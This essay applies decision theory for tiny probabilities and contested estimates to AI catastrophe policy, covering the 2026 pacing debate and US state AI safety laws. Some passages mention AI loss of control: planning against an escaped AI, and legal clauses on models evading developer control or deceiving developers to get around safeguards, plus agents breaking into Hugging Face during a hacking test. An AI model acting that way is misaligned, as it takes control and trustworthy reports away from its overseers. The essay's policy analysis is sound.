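Philosophers have not found a satisfying theory of how to weigh very small probabilities of very large stakes, but planners have a practical reason to be cautious about such estimates even without one. A probability of 1 in 10^15 comes from a model, and the chance that the model is wrong is vastly greater than 1 in 10^15. The true probability could be much higher, or the action could have the opposite effect, so an estimate that small mostly reflects the model's assumptions.

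### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a similar breakdown can come from ordinary statistics. It has two causes.

As possible losses grow, their probability may not shrink fast enough to offset their size. If researchers knew exactly how widely outcomes vary, they could often use a bell curve, on which the probability of extreme events quickly becomes negligible. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it may be larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a curve with fatter tails, which means extreme events are more likely. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as a bell curve's.

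Meanwhile the harm grows too fast as consumption falls. Losing half of one's income is unpleasant for a rich person and can be fatal for a poor one. In economists' usual formula, with a curvature α above 1, the harm has no limit as consumption approaches zero.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, sets out a simpler version. It assumes that the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k near zero, so a smaller k means a fatter tail, and that harm is proportional to 1/c^(α − 1). The expected harm from consumption levels near zero is then finite only if k + 2 − α is greater than zero.

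We can divide low consumption into bands, from a half to a quarter of today's level, from a quarter to an eighth, and so on. Each band is less likely than the one above it but more harmful.

| Curvature α | Tail k | Probability of each band, relative to the one above | Harm in each band, relative to the one above | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 times | 2.8 times | Halves each time |
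| 3.5 | 1 | 0.25 times | 5.7 times | Grows 1.4 times each time |

In the upper row, the contributions add up to twice the first one. In the lower row, they keep growing, so the expected loss is infinite. Comparing two policies by expected loss is then impossible, because both losses are infinite.

Weitzman's result is stronger because he applies the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially, while the probability of those outcomes falls only as a power law. The expected value of that extra unit is therefore infinite, however many observations researchers have. He called this the dismal theorem. His motivating example was an estimate, which he described as "unbelievably crude", that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10 °C with 5 percent probability and by more than 20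 °C with 1 percent probability.

Weitzman knew that nobody's losses can be infinite, so he set a minimum level of consumption based on what people would pay to avoid death. This makes the expected loss finite, but its size depends on the minimum. In the lower row of the table, moving the minimum from 1 percent of today's consumption to 0.1 percent more than triples the expected loss, and an analyst cannot determine from evidence which minimum to use. Weitzman concluded that vague knowledge of an extreme risk is a reason to give it more weight, whereas analysts often leave such risks out because they are speculative.

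### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus accepted that tails can matter a great deal but thought the conditions for Weitzman's dismal theorem rarely hold. The theorem requires either very fat tails or very strong risk aversion, and it also requires harm to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He finds this last assumption unrealistic. It implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000, whereas real societies tolerate minute risks when removing them would be ruinous. The theorem's fanaticism about disasters therefore comes from its formula for harm rather than from evidence about the climate.

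He also thought that data on ancient climates put a limit, though a high one, on how sensitive temperature is to greenhouse gases. He found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for planners is that the theorem contains no policies. An asteroid that nobody could deflect might make the expected loss infinite, but it would not affect any decision. Planners need to know how much a policy changes the tail. Nordhaus suggests a test for building near an earthquake fault. The planner works out a safe distance using only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, then repeats the calculation with rarer and rarer ones. If the distance settles down, the planner can safely leave out the rarest earthquakes. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the decision depends on the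 tail.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particular formalism, and those ideas seem the right part to keep. Nordhaus's reply rebuts the infinite result, but it applies poorly to AI because there is no record of past losses of control from which to estimate a tail. For AI extinction, the awkward choice of a minimum becomes a choice between counting 8.2 billion lives and counting 10^16.

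### Risk aversion and extinction

Under expected value, a gamble is as good as a certain outcome equal to its average, but many people think a cautious person should not value the two equally. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each step up to the next better one, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If that function squares the chance, a 50 percent chance of 100, with nothing otherwise, is worth 25 instead of 50, so a cautious person would prefer a certain 40.

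Squaring probabilities to be more cautious doesn't stop the trades that lead to fanaticism. Cutting a probability by 1 percent reduces its square by about 2 percent, and a prize ten times larger easily outweighs that. Beckstead and Thomas note that this approach avoids fanaticism only if utility has an upper limit, and the same is true of expected utility theory.

Cautious people put preventing extinction first if extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Suppose survival certainly leads to a good future, and a policy removes a 1 percent chance of extinction. With the squared function, the policy is worth about twice its expected value. But survival can also lead to something worse than extinction, and then cautious people may not put preventing extinction first. The numbers below are invented, and extinction counts as 0.

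| If humanity survives | Value | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful future | +1,000 | 10 percent |
| Mediocre future | +10 | 80 percent |
| Terrible future | −500 | 10 percent |

The expected value of survival is 100 + 8 − 50 = 58, so an ordinary maximiser wants humanity to survive. The cautious person starts at −500, then adds 510 × 0.9² for the improvement from terrible to mediocre and 990 × 0.1² for the improvement from mediocre to wonderful, which gives about −77. She therefore ranks extinction above survival, and with these numbers any policy that lowers the chance of extinction makes things worse by her standards.

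This result doesn't give anyone a good reason to welcome extinction. It depends on a substantial chance of a terrible future, and it leaves out the 8 billion people whom extinction would kill. Many people would take it as evidence against the theory, or against adding up the value of a whole future in this way. But it means that "better safe than sorry" supports preventing extinction only for people who think extinction is the worst outcome. People who worry most about suffering think some futures would be worse, so for them caution supports making those futures less likely.

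### Not knowing which way an action points

All of these calculations assume that the planner knows whether an action makes catastrophe more or less likely. Philosophers call the lack of such knowledge cluelessness. A mild form of it is harmless. For example, holding a door for a stranger might change when her children are conceived, and so who is born for the rest of history. But there is no reason to expect those people to be worse than the ones who would otherwise have been born, so the good and bad possibilities cancel out.

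The possible good and bad effects of an action do not cancel when there are real reasons to expect either. Publishing a method for controlling AI systems might help careful developers, or it might make a dangerous product good enough to sell. A pause might give researchers time, or move the work into secret military projects. Suppose a policy lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million if it works and raises it by the same amount if it backfires. With 10^16 lives at stake, someone 51 percent confident that it works expects it to save 200 million people, while someone 49 percent confident expects it to kill 200 million. Nobody can defend 51 percent against 49 for a question like this, so the number of lives at stake gives no guidance.

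Cluelessness is a strong objection to acting on remote effects alone, but a weaker objection to measures with few ways to backfire. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens could do harm, but its benefits are much easier to name. An adviser who is unsure whether a measure would help or harm overall can also pay for research that might show which. Ignoring the distant future would make decisions simpler, but they would still affect it.

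### Whether AI catastrophe belongs here

Pascal put the probability that the mugger was honest at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The median superforecaster put the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, which is about 38 trillion times higher, and the AI researchers surveyed gave even higher figures. These estimates may be badly wrong, but anyone who accepts one of them is mistaken to dismiss the danger as a Pascal's mugging, because people routinely prepare for risks of that size.

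A single policy changes the probability by much less. Even so, the AI research that Shulman and Thornley consider would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 1 in 65,000, counting only American lives saved over the next few decades. Aviation regulators and vaccine committees deal with smaller probabilities than that.

If 10,000 researchers together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each would account for a reduction of about one in a million, equivalent in expectation to saving 8,200 of the people now alive. The EA Forum article compares work on such causes to voting, where a single ballot hardly ever decides the result, yet nobody considers voting a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison also shows why a rule of ignoring small probabilities should not apply person by person, since every voter would then stay at home. But it is imperfect, because votes are certain to add up to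 a result, while all 10,000 researchers might be working on something that turns out not to matter.

A practical check is to leave out future generations and see whether the argument still holds. The researcher's argument holds even if her estimate is a thousand times too high. The argument of the man in the pub does not, because a 1 in 10^15 chance of saving everyone alive is worth about a hundred-thousandth of a life. His pint looks worthwhile only if he also counts 10^16 people who may never exist.

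The check leaves out future people, so it will not satisfy someone who holds the total view, which treats that omission as a moral error. Such a person faces the problem of tiny probabilities even if an AI catastrophe is quite likely. If Thorstad is right, the improbable part is the long, safe future that would have to follow avoiding the catastrophe. Someone who doubts that such a future will come, but still bases the decision on how large it would be, is making the same sort of bet as Pascal.

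## Choosing when probabilities are not agreed

Officials planning for advanced AI often can't agree on how likely different outcomes are, but they still have to act. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, some that need no probabilities and others that use a range of them.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government has to decide what companies may do with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It can let them proceed at full speed, slow them down, or halt the work. AI then proves either benign or hazardous. Each combination of policy and outcome has an invented score, from 0 for a disaster to 100 for the best result.

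| | AI is benign | AI is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| Slow | 80 | 40 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst scores are 0 for Proceed, 40 for Slow and 50 for Halt, so a government that follows maximin would choose Halt.

An option's regret is the gap between its score and the best score available in the same state of the world. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. If AI is benign, Proceed scores highest and Slow scores 20 points less. If AI is hazardous, Halt scores highest and Slow scores 10 points less. The largest regret is 20 for Slow and 50 for each of the others, so this rule selects Slow.

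Calculating expected value requires p, the probability that AI is hazardous. Proceed is worth 100 − 100p, Slow is worth 80 − 40p, and Halt is worth 50 whatever p is. Proceed is best when p is below one third, Slow is best from there up to three quarters, and Halt is best above that. Two advisers who estimate p at 40 and 70 percent should therefore both recommend Slow, but an adviser who estimates it at 30 percent should recommend Proceed.

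Maximin ignores how much a government gives up. If benign AI at full speed were worth 10,000 points because it cured most diseases, maximin would still select Halt. Minimax regret would switch to Proceed, since slowing would now give up 9,920 points.

Under minimax regret, however, adding an option that the government rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the original table also includes a huge defence programme, scoring 95 if AI is hazardous and 10 if it is benign. The government rejects the programme because its largest regret is 90. But the programme raises the best available score against hazardous AI from 50 to 95, which lifts Slow's largest regret to 55. Halt's stays at 50, so the government now halts instead of slowing.

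### Adding a rival

The table leaves out the outcome that politicians mention most, in which a rival country overtakes.

| | AI is benign | AI is hazardous | A rival overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Slow | 80 | 40 | 45 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Halt's worst score is now 10, so maximin now selects Slow, although hazardous AI is as dangerous as before. Minimax regret still selects Slow. The expected-value thresholds hardly change. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of overtaking, the government should proceed when the chance of hazard is below about 32 percent instead of 33, and halt when it is above 77.5 percent instead of 75.

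Worst-case rules have trouble here because every option has a worst case, so the answer depends on which states are listed. Adding a state can even make maximin select Proceed. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a writer affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard, describes a scenario in which a government panics after a terrorist attack and restricts all new models to laboratories and national security. China responds with its own secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. If a planner adds a state like this and scores it 30 for Proceed, −10 for Slow and −20 for Halt, Proceed has the least bad worst case.

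A planner who refuses to add far-fetched states because they are too unlikely is using probabilities after all. Expected value gives an unlikely state little weight, whereas maximin gives it full weight once it is on the list.

### When caution makes sense

The economist John Harsanyi made the classic attack on maximin in 1975. He was answering the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it would use maximin. In Harsanyi's example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or a much better one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash, so under maximin he should stay. Harsanyi added that someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street. The job example works only because Harsanyi sets aside every way of dying in New York. Otherwise the worst case would be death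 in both cities, and maximin would favor neither job.

Rawls had a partial answer, because he recommended maximin only when the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst results of the other options intolerable. The job offer meets none of these conditions. AI might meet the third, but it seems to fail the second, because most people would care a great deal about a cure for cancer.

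Harsanyi thought people should act on their own best probabilities, and treat cases as equally likely when they have no reason to think one more likely than another. In the two-state table, that makes the chance of hazard 50 percent, which favours Slow. But if the planner splits benign AI into three cases (it cures diseases, speeds up office work or disappoints) and gives each the same scores as before, the chance of hazard falls to 25 percent, which favours Proceed. The choice this rule recommends therefore also depends on how the states are listed.

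The precautionary principle is the best-known political version of this caution. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these versions forbid everything, including regulation, because regulation has risks too. Defenders can reply that the principle applies to new activities and not to leaving things alone. That distinction is useful for a new pesticide, but it is less clear for AI in late 2026, when leaving things alone could mean either training no new models or letting companies go on as they are.

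In his 2020 article *Maximin*, Sunstein calls the rule a poor one for regulators in general but identifies four situations in which it is attractive:

- The worst case is very bad and fairly likely.
- The worst case is very unlikely, but bad enough that preventing it is still worth the cost on average.
- The probability of extreme outcomes has a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities at all.

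Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends prevention when the worst case is likely enough or bad enough, so maximin adds something only when tails are fat or probabilities are missing. Even then, Sunstein warns that prevention may be very expensive, or may rule out "miracles", outcomes as good as the worst case is bad. AI may make both kinds of outcome possible. His conditions therefore support cheap precautions, such as guarding a model's weights against theft, better than they support a halt.

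### Using a range of probabilities

Planners who can't agree on one probability may still agree on a range. A well-known experiment suggests that people treat a range differently from a single figure. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because red and black would each need a chance below 50 percent.

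Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this caution into a rule in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The chooser keeps a set of probability distributions, works out each option's expected value under every one of them, and judges the option by the lowest result. Applied to the two-state table, it gives:

| Chance that AI is hazardous | Proceed | Slow | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
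| 5 to 20 percent | 80 | 72 | 50 | Proceed |
| 10 to 40 percent | 60 | 64 | 50 | Slow |
| 10 to 80 percent | 20 | 48 | 50 | Halt |
| 0 to 100 percent | 0 | 40 | 50 | Halt |

The rule becomes expected value when the range contains a single probability, and maximin when it runs from 0 to 1. In this table, only the highest probability of catastrophe in the range affects the choice, so the most pessimistic adviser's estimate determines the policy. A government that includes every published estimate of AI catastrophe in its range will therefore halt.

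Once a rival is included, which estimate is more pessimistic depends on the option. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of hazardous AI at 50 percent and of a rival overtaking at 10 percent, while another puts them at 5 and 60 percent. Proceed's lowest score is 46, on the first adviser's figures, and Halt's is 26, on the second's. Slow scores about 57 on both, so its lowest score is the highest of the three and the rule selects it. The rule improves on maximin because a state that every adviser thinks unlikely counts for little. Somebody still has to decide which advisers are credible, and in a political dispute that choice may matter more than the rule.

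### Robust decision making, step by step

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out another approach in 2003, robust decision making. Planners using it look for a plan that does acceptably well across many futures, even if it is best in none. In outline, they take four steps:

1. List the options, the uncertainties and what would count as an acceptable result.
2. Test every option in a large number of futures, often with a computer model.
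3. Find out which conditions make a promising option fail.
4. Change the option to cover those conditions, or arrange to watch for them, and test it again.

In the three-state table, if the minimum acceptable score is 40, only Slow is acceptable in every state. If the minimum is 45, no option is acceptable in every state. Slow then fails when AI is hazardous, and planners might look for ways to raise that score, for example by requiring companies to spend the extra time on safety research. Planners still have to choose which states to consider, but the method makes them look for states in which their preferred plan fails.

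*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) applies these principles to AI. The researchers object that governments usually predict the most serious risk and then prepare for it. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms. The researchers therefore asked what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, rather than which crisis is most likely.

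The researchers covered four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. For each class they chose three factors with two possible values each, such as whether anyone intends the outcome, and looked for published scenarios to fit the eight combinations. They wanted variety, partly because American planners had once built a list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the list was skewed towards terrorism as a result. But when several AI scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers chose the most severe, so their library of fewer than 30 scenarios is skewed towards severe outcomes.

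Next they listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, they judged whether the crisis would call for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored how much it would help and how much its use would harm others. Finally, they applied five decision rules and calculated the share of scenarios in which each capability passed.

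| Rule | When a capability passes in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | It is load-bearing, and the crisis threatens humanity's existence |

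Most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking. Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest almost everywhere. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilisation passed in only 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off a system in use passed in 32 percent, the highest share of any option under that rule. Planning for existential scenarios added only one family of capabilities to those already needed for global catastrophes, which was containing models, their computing power, their deployment and the infrastructure around them.

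Mengesha and colleagues also found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities they had rated, and that the response would fail if any one of the 12 were missing. On these ratings, a government that paid for only 10 of the 12 would have a response close to useless against an escaped AI, though a similar shortfall might be acceptable in flood defence. Governments would also be less able to improvise in a crisis involving loss of control or concentrated power than in a biological or cyber attack, for which they already have agencies.

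The researchers are right to treat these results as tentative, because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves. They suggest that if the ranking stays stable in a larger study, a government could act before agreeing on its attitude to risk. That reads too much into the stability, because four of the five rules use the same test of effectiveness, and the fifth, which uses a stricter test, changed the ranking. Coordination is also useful in nearly every crisis almost by definition. As the paper acknowledges, giving every scenario equal weight is a choice too, since the contents of the library then act as hidden probabilities.

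The method works best for measures a government can add to whatever else it is doing. A government can train crisis staff and still let its AI companies proceed, but it can't both let them proceed and halt them. Mengesha and colleagues also leave open when a government should start paying for the expensive capabilities.

### Preparing before the argument ends

Sarma and colleagues begin their discussion of timing with a common argument they call the asymmetry of costs. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the result could be disastrous. If it comes in 2050, early preparation will have wasted little, because trained staff and good tests of AI systems are useful anyway. This is an informal version of minimax regret, and it is persuasive as long as preparing early really does waste little.

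They also give the case against it. Badly designed rules can favour big companies that can afford to comply, hinder defensive uses of AI, and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions people never attempted, so these losses are easy to overlook beside a vivid catastrophe. Taken to extremes, the asymmetry would justify almost any spending on safety.

Their answer is to start with measures that help on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. For everything else, the right trigger depends on the policy:

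- Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, before anyone sells them, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue at a steady pace, because stopping and starting is wasteful.
- Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments have to build the system that delivers it years earlier.

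Assuming short timelines for security applies a worst-case rule to a limited area. This is reasonable there because little is lost if an evaluation team is set up too early.

Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against making the response automatic. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People also dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it. For example, Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, and officials could argue for months about whether that means AI has automated half of the company's research.

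Leaving the response open is also risky. When a threshold is crossed, the companies with most to lose from a slowdown will argue for another interpretation, and a government that hasn't committed itself may do nothing. Mengesha and colleagues point out that states need to know well beforehand who will act and with what authority. A sensible compromise is to fix in advance who must meet, what evidence companies must hand over, and what happens if the meeting reaches no decision.

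Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change, but they recommend a similar policy in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call it resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with surprises without first agreeing on which ones will come. It includes protecting institutions such as the free press, requiring companies to report incidents, and strengthening defences where attacks arrive, for instance with email filters and software updates. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted developers, because they think it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. They also think it would make society fragile, since a flaw in one of a few dominant models could affect everyone at once.

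Resilience is a good response to a wave of AI-assisted fraud, or even to a large cyberattack, because the victims can still repair the damage. It would do little after a takeover, because nobody could organise the recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor think a sudden takeover is very unlikely, so their policy of resilience depends on a probability estimate as much as their opponents' policies do.

### The dispute over pacing in 2026

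These arguments became practical in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing", or deliberately slowing, automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He says that not building AI gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless, a dilemma much like the one in the three-state table.

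He rejected a slowdown in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies use it to work on alignment. That is why he gives Slow a much better score than Proceed if AI is hazardous.

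Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States must not give up its lead over China. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than slowing and have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

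These positions could come from different rules, but small changes to the scores in the three-state table are enough to produce all of them.

| Changed judgement | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slow | Slow |
| A rival's lead would be a catastrophe (Slow scores −20 and Halt −50 if it happens) | Proceed | Proceed |
| A rival's lead would be tolerable (Halt scores 45 if it happens) | Halt | Slow |
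| Slowing buys hardly any safety (Slow scores 5 if AI is hazardous) | Halt | Slow, narrowly |

Trump's view resembles the second row. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes the assumption behind it. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Someone who took these doubts further than Bauschard does would reach the third row, where a halt looks much safer.

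The last row is closest to the view of critics who think pacing is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei simply asserts that careful work will keep the risks of much stronger systems very small. If it won't, a slower race still leads to the same outcome.

A pause could also fail in practice. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* warns that companies barred from training new models might compete even harder to sell their existing ones before the ban ends. A pause could also entrench the leading companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested bombs. It considers giving safety research time to catch up a more convincing reason for a pause than giving society time to adapt, because governments reacted quickly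 to Covid-19 but slowly to climate change.

Who sets the pace matters as well. The investor Michael Burry, quoted by Asianet Newsable, calls the proposal self-serving because slowing down favours the companies in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry police itself. Self-interest doesn't make the argument for slowing wrong, but it is a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the scores, since the worst case for a company preparing to sell shares differs from the worst case for everyone else.

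Amodei seems to accept part of this, since he now wants binding law. His second essay, on 30 November, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also wants an agency to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't say where to set the thresholds, which is the hardest question about triggers.

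Anthropic's own measures are much smaller than the year or two of delay that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will try a 14-day waiting period and has put off the initial training of its next model until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks. A company with a lead of only about two months could still lose most of it by waiting six weeks alone. OpenAI also acknowledges the competitive disadvantage of delay. Its leaders responded the same day by proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

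Some measures make sense whichever row of the table is right. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend "low-regret" steps that would have few downsides if the risks prove exaggerated. The Institute for Progress report behind their argument includes working with China on guidelines for rapid gains in AI capabilities and preparing ways to verify them. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's, is another such measure, and OpenAI has agreed to it. Evaluators would help a government whether it wants to slow down or to find out if it can safely proceed.

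Verification could change the decision. If the United States and China could check that neither was training more powerful models, neither would have to fear being overtaken, and the table would no longer need the rival's column. Maximin would then select Halt again, while minimax regret would still select Slow. Someone who supports slowing only because of China should therefore want a halt as soon as both sides can verify one. Amodei's other reasons for opposing a halt, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would still apply, but they depend on how likely he thinks those outcomes are. Verification is difficult, however, because a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a model, and inspections intrusive enough to catch this could concentrate power in the inspectors.

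## Worst cases in law, safety engineering and contingency plans

Legislators, engineers and emergency planners have to write down which disasters to consider and how much effort to spend on them, without waiting for everyone to agree on a decision rule.

### What American states call a catastrophe

California was the first state to pass a law about catastrophic risk from AI, in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

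- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York adopted the same definition when it amended its act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical". The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* means five to eight companies in California.

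The figure of 50 looks like a compromise rather than a calculated threshold. An earlier draft analysed by a California State Assembly committee set the threshold at 100 people, and New York's original act also used 100 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

None of these laws bans a model for being too dangerous. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it defines its own danger thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to securities law, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves the public to judge them. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028. In New York and Illinois the fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a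 company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6 percent of that revenue.

The laws set a lower bar for a "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A single death or injury is enough if somebody stole the model's weights or the developer lost control of the model. An incident can also qualify without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and its reported damage was far below $1 billion, so it could qualify only under the deception clause. Whether it does is open to argument, because the agents were taking a hacking test, though not one designed to make them deceive OpenAI.

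### What the definition leaves out

Under these laws, an accident that seriously injures 51 people is in the same category as one that kills all 8.2 billion. The definition also doesn't specify a probability, so a "material" risk could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. A company could satisfy the law with a framework that treats the injury of 51 people and human extinction alike.

The single-incident rule and the list of three behaviours exclude a lot of ordinary violence. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, describe using leading AI systems to operate captured weapons, study failed attacks and make bombs deadlier. Each improvement is small, but Juelich argues that they add up to a more effective organisation. Breaking Defense (2026) describes how a group that learns to use one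 captured weapon can seize more. Even a single bombing that killed 60 people would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk if a person planned it with a chatbot's help, because the definition counts such help only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Gradual disempowerment is further outside the definition. If people lose their influence over decades because institutions no longer need them, there is no incident, death or property damage. Kilian (2024) studies how AI could destabilise trust, shift power and erode people's ability to make decisions, and proposes scenario mapping and simulation for such risks. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so a president who used AI to concentrate power by legal means would be exempt, however long the result lasted.

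There are good reasons for a narrow legal definition. A court can count deaths after an explosion, but it would struggle to decide when citizens had lost their influence. Guarding a model's weights and watching for misuse also helps against disasters much larger than the legal minimum. This defence works for takeover and terrorism, because the same precautions apply at every scale, but it fails for disempowerment, which could happen even if every company followed its framework perfectly.

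The definition of "catastrophic risk" may also be slow to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the requirement doesn't cover "catastrophic risk". Congress could make larger changes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give companies a duty of care, override state laws and let the federal government stop a release. A House bill would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors proposed in November to let stronger state rules stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

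### The risks that other industries tolerate

Older safety rules set a limit on how often a disaster may happen, as well as how bad it has to be.

| Field | Event | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Large airliners | One kind of system failure that would destroy the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| American nuclear power | Serious damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
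| British industrial sites | One accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| American state AI laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | None |

Regulators based the airliner figure on past accidents, which occurred at a rate of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

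In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed a limit of 0.02 percent a year for nearly the same event that the state AI laws cover. Experts in the MIT study gave 18 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or about 2.1 percent a year. That is roughly a hundred times the British limit, and the catastrophes could be 20,000 times as deadly. The comparison is a little unfair, because the British limit applies to one site and the experts considered AI everywhere. But if eight developers each ran a risk right at the limit, the total would still be only 0.16 percent a year.

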